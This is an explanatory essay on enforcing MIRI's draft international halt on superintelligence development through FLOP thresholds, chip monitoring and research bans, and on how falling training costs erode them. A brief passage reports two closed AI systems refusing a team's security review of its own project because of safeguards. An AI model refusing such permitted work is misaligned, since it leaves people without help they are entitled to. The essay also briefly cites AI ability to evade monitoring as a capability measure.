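# Enforcing a global AI halt as training gets cheaper and chips leak

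## How a compute-based halt works and why it might decay

A compute-based halt is an international agreement to stop AI development toward superintelligence by controlling the hardware it needs. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No country has signed such an agreement. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes moving the world's AI chips into facilities that inspectors can watch and capping the computation that anyone may use to train a model.

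A compute-based halt may become less effective over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a limit that stops a dangerous project this year may not stop it five years from now. Chips that escape monitoring make the problem worse. How serious the problem is depends on what training involves and what hardware it requires.

### Training, FLOP and AI chips

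A modern AI model is a collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The biggest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Training sets these weights, starting from values that are close to random. A program feeds the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers usually follow this long first stage with post-training, a shorter round that shapes the model for particular uses. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference.

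Training consists of arithmetic, so the size of a training run can be measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A common approximation is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each word fragment of training text, so a model with 100 billion weights that trains on 1.7 trillion fragments uses about 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. Scher and colleagues list the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had passed 10^25 by 2025.

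An ordinary processor could do these calculations, but far too slowly. AI chips do many multiplications in parallel, and fast links let thousands of chips share one training run. Because the chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, which has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The research organization Epoch AI puts the H100's speed at about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar of its price. At roughly $31,000 a chip, the price implied by MIRI's 2025 figures, that comes to 7 × 10^14 operations per second. At full speed, a single H100 would need about 45 years to do 10^24 operations, and a thousand would need about two and a half weeks. Real training runs fall short of peak speed, and at half that speed both times would double.

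Training also takes algorithms and data, but anyone can copy those to a drive or send them abroad, which leaves inspectors with nothing to count. Chips are physical objects, and frontier developers need a great many of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, at $7 billion and its power draw at 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Installed capacity is concentrated in a few places as well. The think tank The Future Society estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%.

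### The parts of MIRI's draft

Because of those shares, the draft starts as a deal between the United States and China, with other countries to join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. An Executive Council, at first just the two countries, would decide by unanimous consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor facilities and update the technical definitions.

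Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. For runs between the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and the Strict Threshold, a developer must report the code, the data and the expected size of the run, and get approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The technical body can pause the run if it finds something alarming. Runs below the Monitored Threshold need no permission. Post-training has a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP. These limits are conservative because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. They would make it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1 again.

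A halt works only if the chips can be monitored. Owners of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move it into a monitored facility, a step known in the draft as consolidation. That much hardware was worth about $500,000 in 2025 and is roughly what a well-funded university lab has. Intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and other leads. Inside the facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, and a facility whose chips they could not verify would have to close.

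The tools for such checks are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026), a survey by the LessWrong contributor David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allow the centers to reopen.

To control new chips, the technical body would monitor the few plants that make AI chips. Plants it did not monitor would shut, and sales of chips or chipmaking equipment would need its approval. Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, even though it would be much easier than hunting for old ones. Output grows so fast that the old chips would soon be a small fraction of the total, but Scher and colleagues focus on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because growth in declared data centers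 does not make a hidden one less dangerous.

Then there is the ban on research, which the authors themselves call controversial and "normally a bad idea". Their reasoning is that capability comes both from more computation and from better algorithms, so a limit on one leaves progress free to continue through the other. The draft restricts work on:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
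- more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them
- decentralized training, meaning the training of one model on groups of chips at separate sites linked by ordinary internet connections

Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would stay legal. MIRI expects the ban to be manageable partly because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Governments would interview these researchers and offer channels for whistleblowers. Inspectors at the permitted mid-sized runs would also look for unfamiliar training methods, which would be evidence that somebody had broken the rules.

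A signatory that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection, which is an examination of a site at short notice. Penalties begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. In the extreme case, the draft authorizes targeted cyber or military action against a facility that is developing ASI, including in countries outside the agreement. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, during which the coalition may act to ensure that the state does not keep the capacity to pursue ASI.

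The authors want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. One condition they suggest for lifting them is a years-long record of success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They do not promise that the agreement will remain effective for that long. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately, in late 2025, but that advances in AI capabilities or development methods "could hurt its efficacy".

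Scher and colleagues name some of those advances. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have improved models by letting them compute for longer before answering, and a cap on training does not prevent that kind of gain. An approach to AI other than deep learning, the current technique of training large networks of weights, might need far less computation, and the draft agreement would not hold up if it succeeded. The scheme also depends on the halt beginning before anyone has trained a model that can automate much of AI research. After that point, governments would have to control running models as well as training them, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive. They foresee leaders having to weigh the risk that a covert project builds ASI despite the agreement against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building it themselves.

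### Plan A and Plan S

The main alternative shares MIRI's approach to chips but lets development continue. *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors at the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and move nearly all AI chips into data centers that each side may audit. Companies then train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise in step. They stop for some years at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those models for alignment research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. MIRI would keep dangerous methods secret, whereas Plan A would have companies be open about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios in its *First look* (2026). Larsen, Kokotajlo and their co-authors also describe a stricter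 variant, Plan S, a long shutdown that stops both frontier development and research on algorithms.

### The argument for decay

Part of the case for Plan A's deadline is that a long halt would become harder to enforce. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains why in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. AI systems that need a city-sized data center to train today may later need only a university's hardware, and by then anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

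1. The computation needed to train a dangerous system keeps falling.
2. Research on algorithms continues despite bans.
3. Some chips stay outside monitoring.
4. Small or scattered clusters of chips can do the training.
5. Inspectors and intelligence agencies cannot find such clusters.

So at some point a group outside the monitored system can train a dangerous model without anyone noticing, and the halt has expired.

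Continued research reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability, which makes every hidden chip more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of threefold a year. If that rate held, a run that occupied a thousand H100s when the halt began would fit on 16, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, in a little under four years. The argument doesn't specify when the halt would fail. A slower fall in computation or a smaller hidden stock would delay that point, possibly by a long way, and the argument would no longer hold if enforcers could permanently prevent any one of the steps it depends on.

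This argument also considers only technology. Alexander thinks the larger danger to a slow plan is that the deal falls apart, as arms control treaties have. By his count, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept much of this argument. They agree that the computation needed for training will keep falling for as long as research continues, until widespread consumer computers become dangerous and monitoring data centers is no longer enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they effectively concede that detection fails at that scale. They also assume that some owners will refuse to hand over their chips.

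The draft mainly tries to stop the research that would reduce the computation needed for training. If the ban works, that requirement stops falling, or falls too slowly for a home computer ever to meet it. Consolidating chips and monitoring factories are meant to keep the hidden stock of chips small. The prohibition on decentralized-training research is meant to stop scattered clusters from working as one, and whistleblowers, national intelligence and challenge inspections are meant to expose the clusters that exist. If better algorithms still emerge, the technical body can lower the training thresholds to match. In an emergency its Director-General can do so alone, and the change can stand for up to thirty days before the Executive Council has to approve it.

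## Where the training limits are set and what they miss

Article IV of MIRI's draft sets a Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, both of which the technical body could lower. Runs between the two need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspector, and either can refuse or demand changes. During the run, the developer may make small changes that the technical body has cleared in advance, and must hand over checkpoints (copies of the partly trained model) on request. Inspectors cannot take data out of the building. The technical body can make exceptions for safety testing, medical AI or self-driving vehicles, and those runs may exceed 10^24 FLOP.

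Two definitions make it harder to pass off a large run as a small one. Scher and colleagues count as training any process that adjusts a model's weights through learning, including later fine-tuning and large searches over trial configurations. They also count operations either as performed or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher. Chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so without this rule a developer could record two 8-bit operations as one.

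### Why 10^24 and 10^22

The thresholds limit training FLOP, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would rather limit what models can do. MIRI explains in a post on the thresholds that an inspector can calculate the FLOP of a planned run beforehand, but a model's abilities show only after training, when it may be too late to contain it. The post also covers why nobody can calculate a safe threshold.

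Developers use scaling laws, the regular relationship between training FLOP and a model's error in predicting text, to forecast a big model's error from small experiments. These laws would be more useful for setting training limits if there were a reliable way to convert prediction error into real-world abilities, but no one has one. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt actually stopped that progress.

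The Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a guess, which MIRI calls a gamble, that this much compute is not enough to train ASI with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It therefore set the limit below the compute used to train some models it does not consider dangerous, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A training run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars. Models at the 10^22 FLOP scale have so far looked harmless. MIRI also expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect, and wanted to leave some room for progress in the meantime.

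Existing laws set much higher thresholds. A reader of MIRI's post pointed to 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. These thresholds trigger duties for developers of large models rather than bans on the models. The reader suspected that lawmakers chose the thresholds for political feasibility rather than from a safety analysis, and MIRI agreed.

California's threshold may already be too high to catch strong models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June, and that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

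The totals include post-training, according to backslashN (2026). *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, calls the news really bad for agreements built on tracking compute. Its example is Plan A, which assumes that openness about algorithms is safe because every cluster big enough to exploit them is monitored. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26.

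Some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with less than a hundred times the compute allowed by MIRI's Strict Threshold. MIRI chose that threshold with the algorithms of mid-2025 in mind. Algorithms have since improved, using up part of the margin MIRI left for progress, so an agreement signed today with the same threshold would allow stronger models than MIRI expected. The draft agreement lets negotiators choose a lower threshold.

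A lower threshold is harder to enforce, because a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000 chips is much harder to notice than a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000. MIRI chose not to give this much weight, but one commenter on the post thought it should be central. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for ASI, the commenter wrote, a single H100 could do the training in about 27 hours, and a plan should avoid ever having to enforce such a limit. The concern is valid, but the size at which training becomes dangerous does not depend on what inspectors can enforce.

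### How the limit on cluster size helps

The size of a training run is its computing speed multiplied by its duration. With a limit on size alone, someone with enough hidden chips could exceed it within days, so the draft also limits speed by requiring owners to move any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues assume that violators would train in 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak speed, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic. Each H100 would then do about 10^15 useful FLOP per second, somewhat more than the 7 × 10^14 that Epoch AI's price figures imply. At that speed, one H100 would need 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to do 10^22 FLOP, and the other times are scaled from this one.

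| Hardware | 10^22 FLOP (Monitored Threshold) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training cap) | 10^24 FLOP (Strict Threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 116 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 16 H100s | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

The largest cluster that can legally stay outside monitoring, 16 H100s, would need about 730 days to reach the Strict Threshold. MIRI notes that no known training run has lasted nearly that long and that somebody might discover one that did. The same cluster would pass the Monitored Threshold after a week, with no inspector there to stop it. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think that whatever 16 H100s can train in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk.

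The draft also tries to stop people from passing off a large cluster as several smaller ones. Chips count as one cluster if they sit at the same site, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. These rules help only if someone can find the cluster. A thousand hidden H100s would complete a forbidden training run in 12 days, and MIRI concedes that even the 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably.

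### The whitelist

Developers training above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on a list that the technical body maintains. As MIRI describes it, the list would probably contain algorithms that existed before the agreement. Inspectors reading the training code would flag anything newer. The permitted runs would also give the technical body some idea of how far algorithms had advanced despite the ban, which it needs to know to adjust the thresholds.

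The training limits affect old and new methods differently. With old methods, people can legally train with up to 10^24 FLOP, on the bet that this isn't enough to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). With new, illegal methods, they can train unobserved only up to 10^22 FLOP, because an inspector reads the code for runs above that. MIRI calls it a second gamble that no discovery by illicit researchers will make 10^22 FLOP enough for ASI.

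The second bet is safer if the first has a wide margin. Suppose pre-agreement methods would need just over 10^24 FLOP to produce something dangerous. Secret research would then have to improve efficiency a hundredfold before an unmonitored legal run could do the same, which would take a little over four years at the historical rate of threefold a year. If pre-agreement methods would need 10^27 FLOP, it would take more than ten years. Covert clusters would shorten both periods, because their owners would not submit code to anyone, and MIRI says large ones would remain a problem.

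### Models that are already public

A violator can start from a model that has already been trained. Scher and colleagues report that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so anyone with a copy already has the result of a training run that the agreement would forbid.

Scher and colleagues do not think governments could stop people from using models that predate the agreement, but they think governments could prevent large modifications. Any further training of these models therefore counts as post-training, which has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 is an example of what that limit would block. DeepSeek made it by training an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, to reason through problems. The draft lists V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 at 4 × 10^24. The difference is very rough because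 both numbers are rounded, but it is well above the limit.

The cap will protect less as post-training becomes more efficient, and a hidden group with 16 H100s could reach it in ten weeks anyway. The published models are also getting better. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a software team that asked two leading closed systems, running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for a security review of its own project. Both balked because of their safeguards, not for lack of ability. The team then made progress with Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, whose weights anyone can download. The episode doesn't rank the models, but it shows that freely available weights are good enough for serious security work, and no agreement could recall the copies people already have.

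A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of a stronger published one. This is called distillation, and it gives the new model some of the stronger model's skill with less training. The draft counts the operations that adjust the new model's weights. It does not count those used to train the stronger model, or those used to generate its outputs, because that is inference.

There is little public evidence on how much computation distillation saves. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, credits distillation or data labelling with part of the unusually large efficiency gains of the Chinese models Qwen and R1, but gives no figure. Scher and colleagues would require developers to show inspectors all the training data for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and they list data generation among the methods used to build frontier models. Inspectors could therefore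 object to distillation in a monitored run, but they would not see it in a run below that threshold.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, such as writing a program that has to pass a test, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The draft counts the computing operations used in this training like any others. But one of these operations can improve a model much more than one used to train it to predict text, so two runs of the same size can produce very different models.

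In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining, the long first stage on text, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that for a time, reasoning training on finished models gave gains comparable to those of bigger pretraining runs "for a tiny fraction of the cost".

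The change also shows up across the industry. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast in the two years after about April 2024 as in the two years before. That date only roughly matches the rise of reasoning models, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

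A limit on training also doesn't restrict the gains from letting a model compute longer before it answers, or the number of copies someone runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that, as of November 2026, capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Existing hardware evidently supports more agent work than it used to, without needing a larger training run.

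MIRI's draft agreement caps post-training at a tenth of the Strict Threshold and bans research into new training algorithms, including those for reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues still regard a breakthrough in fine-tuning or inference as a major risk to the agreement, partly because it might come with little warning. For inference, their main defence is to halt before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. The limit on cluster size also helps, because it applies however the chips are used. A group with 16 H100s can run only a limited number of copies of a large model, for a limited time. But the draft lets declared data centers go on running existing models at scale.

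### Perplexity and other yardsticks

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss a different measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm, also called pretraining loss, is

−(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens (word fragments) in a test text and p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. Better prediction means a lower number.

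Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, compared with roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, but Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know which ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on November 30 by calling for limits on how smart superintelligence may get, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

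Perplexity is attractive as a limit for a halt because it measures the result of training. When a better algorithm gets more out of the same number of operations, the model's perplexity falls closer to the limit. With a FLOP threshold, somebody has to notice the improvement and lower the threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws that MIRI's post draws on, replied on December 4. Loss is an excellent research tool, wrote Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but has three drawbacks as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets them out:

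- Loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Developers could adjust their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable, at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

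The first objection is the most damaging because Anthropic's figures directly support it. The second applies mainly to voluntary limits, where companies report their own scores. Inspectors who could read the code and test the model themselves would be harder to fool.

A more basic problem with comparing companies is that they split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, and shorter fragments are easier to guess. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Measuring loss per character of text would remove that distortion, but not the effect of different training data.

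Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what a halt is meant to prevent. They are also harder to turn into a treaty limit because, according to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), no existing measure of AI capability is a true scale, on which each point means the same amount of improvement.

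All of these measures require access to a model. MIRI's inspectors would have this access for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where they could demand checkpoints and pause training. For those runs, a limit on loss or test scores could supplement the FLOP count. It would not help with a covert run, because inspectors cannot test a model they have not found.

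## How fast the computation needed for a given capability falls

Algorithmic efficiency compares two ways of training a model. If an old method reaches some level of capability with C operations and a new method gets there with a tenth of that, the new method is ten times as efficient at that level. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the ratio as a function f(C). To match what the old method does with C operations, the new one needs

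C / f(C).

They use a function because a method's advantage can differ between small and large runs. Most other researchers assume a single number.

A "method" in this sense includes the training data as well as the model's design, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress". The count normally covers only the computation used to train the new model, which overstates the gains from distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, an early language model, with 3% of the training computation. This would normally count as a gain of more than thirtyfold, although making DistilBERT required training BERT first.

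### Catching up and moving ahead

Aaron Scher, first author of MIRI's draft agreement, distinguishes two kinds of progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is how quickly the computation needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much sooner better methods will bring capabilities that nobody has reached yet within the leading developers' budgets.

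Anyone can measure catch-up from a list of released models, their test scores and their training computation. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it involves a counterfactual, such as how good a model 2012 methods would have produced with a modern budget. Researchers usually estimate it by training small models and extrapolating. Scher gives three reasons to expect catch-up to be faster than frontier progress: followers know the goal is reachable, they may know how the leader got there, and they can train on the leader's outputs.

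Catch-up weakens a threshold set below the frontier, as MIRI's is. Models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP already exist, and every year smaller runs gain some of their abilities. Scher's comparison of two Chinese models gives an idea of the speed. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than eight times the Strict Threshold. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and did better on tests, though it took only 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

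The computation needed for a given capability has also fallen around the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for the smallest model that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for guesses. Among major developers, the training computation of the smallest such model fell fiftyfold between early 2023 and early 2025, from about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^21. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

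A halt is meant to prevent ASI, though, which does not exist yet, so the size of the training run that would produce it depends on frontier progress rather than catch-up. Catch-up still matters to the extent that existing models are already dangerous or close to it, for example in their ability to do AI research.

### What researchers have measured

The rate of threefold a year that MIRI's draft cites comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and co-authors. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold improvement over the period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its range of two- to sixfold a year.

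The threefold figure was never precise, and with updated data its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now calls clearly false. He reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

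A further difficulty is that models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability is

capability = k × log(F) + b,

where F is its training FLOP, k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). They found a Δb of 0.297 and a k of 0.168, so the factor is exp(1.77), or about six.

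This estimate is sensitive to k, which comes from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations imply yearly factors of five and four, but Llama 3.1 implies twenty, and the team could not explain why. Their full range is from one, meaning no progress, to fifty. They had too little data to test whether the rate differs between small and large runs, so they assumed it does not.

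In its post on the thresholds, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cited the threefold rate but added that newer data, then unpublished, suggested a much faster one. Scher's analysis followed in December 2025, using capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, and training computation from Epoch AI's database. For each of a dozen capability levels, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least computation. The median slope is a sixteenfold fall per year. A mean using Scher's own subjective weights is 57-fold, rounded to "60×" in the title.

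Each line is based on only two to eight models, and the slopes range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Because the analysis picks the model that used the least computation at each level, an error in one model's estimated computation can look like progress. The index gives recent models an advantage because it includes tests of agent work, which developers had hardly begun to train for two years earlier. The analysis also leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer.

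A commenter on the post objected that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were behind the high rates. Scher recalculated without them and got a median of 16 again and a weighted mean of 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The median deserves more weight than the headline figure because outliers barely affect it. Scher's post had forecast a twentyfold fall over the next year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. The commenter forecast about thirteenfold, still well above threefold.

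After reviewing all of this, Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is that the computation needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The estimate includes post-training, for which there is hardly any public data. One comparison he uses as a check gives a lower rate of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard knowledge test.

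Controlled experiments give much lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a published training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Going from the oldest recipe and data to the newest cut it by a factor of only 1.57 a year. The experiment leaves out synthetic data, post-training and anything companies kept secret, and Patel and Han warn that some methods help only in larger runs.

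Some sources put the rate at three- or fourfold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that these similar numbers describe quite different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running models to estimate that efficiency improved about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. The 2024 paper measured training instead, and a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also about training. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled estimates of both kinds and got about 2.5-fold a year. He notes that published rates differ by an order of magnitude.

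Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. Small experiments with public recipes give the lowest rates. The highest come from tracking the released model that reaches each test score with the least computation, since that model may benefit from distillation, reasoning training and tuning for the test. Someone trying to get around a FLOP limit could also use distillation and reasoning training. The higher estimates therefore better reflect how fast catch-up erodes the threshold, though they are too high by an unknown amount because some models are better at tests than at real work.

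### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablations, removing or replacing one component of a model and measuring how much more computation it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together reduced it 7.9-fold at small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate results. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested, including better datasets, brought the total to about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of the gain they were trying to explain.

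The missing gains may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and underlies today's language models. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. If that trend is extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the size of a notable training run in 2023, an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient. A 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between a bigger model and more text multiplies the gain by another 3.7. The overall gain from 2012 to 2023 comes to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to the Transformer and the 2022 correction account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where successive gains are added rather than multiplied.

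*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar pattern. Josephson's team tested several improvements on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three that help at any model size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, whereas published estimates of the Transformer's gain in large runs are 10- to 50-fold.

These experiments are too limited to support strong conclusions. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and their main result extends the LSTM trend across about five orders of magnitude. They did not test the effect of data, and their study ends before reasoning models appeared. Mertens and colleagues find large savings in small models from major developers, where data, distillation and post-training all contribute. Small runs may therefore have gained little from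 new architectures but much from other improvements.

The biggest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, is large enough to get almost all of the gains from algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues describe. The large gains appear at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in a little over nine days at the speed MIRI assumes. Much smaller training runs may have gained far less. At 10^16 FLOP, according to Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms may have improved only twentyfold in a decade, less than the 32-fold they attribute to hardware. But one H100 does that much computation in about ten seconds, so the smaller gains at that scale would do little to hold back a hidden cluster.

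Scale dependence offers more protection against methods that nobody has found yet. If the next big advance pays off only above 10^26 FLOP, researchers limited to training runs of 10^24 won't benefit from it and may never notice it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version, a model in which capabilities stagnate once training computation stops growing, however good the algorithms become. It also cautions that researchers who can't scale up might focus on getting more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Josephson expects hardware limits to slow progress without ending it, and thinks gains available at any scale make thresholds hard to set.

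### The decay formula

The simplest model of decay assumes a constant yearly rate. If a capability takes C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / r^t.

The time until the requirement reaches some lower level C is

t = ln(C₀ / C) / ln(r).

The Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP is a hundredth of the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it drops from the Strict Threshold to the Monitored Threshold in ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years. If it falls tenfold a year, the drop takes two years. The table applies this formula to the estimates above.

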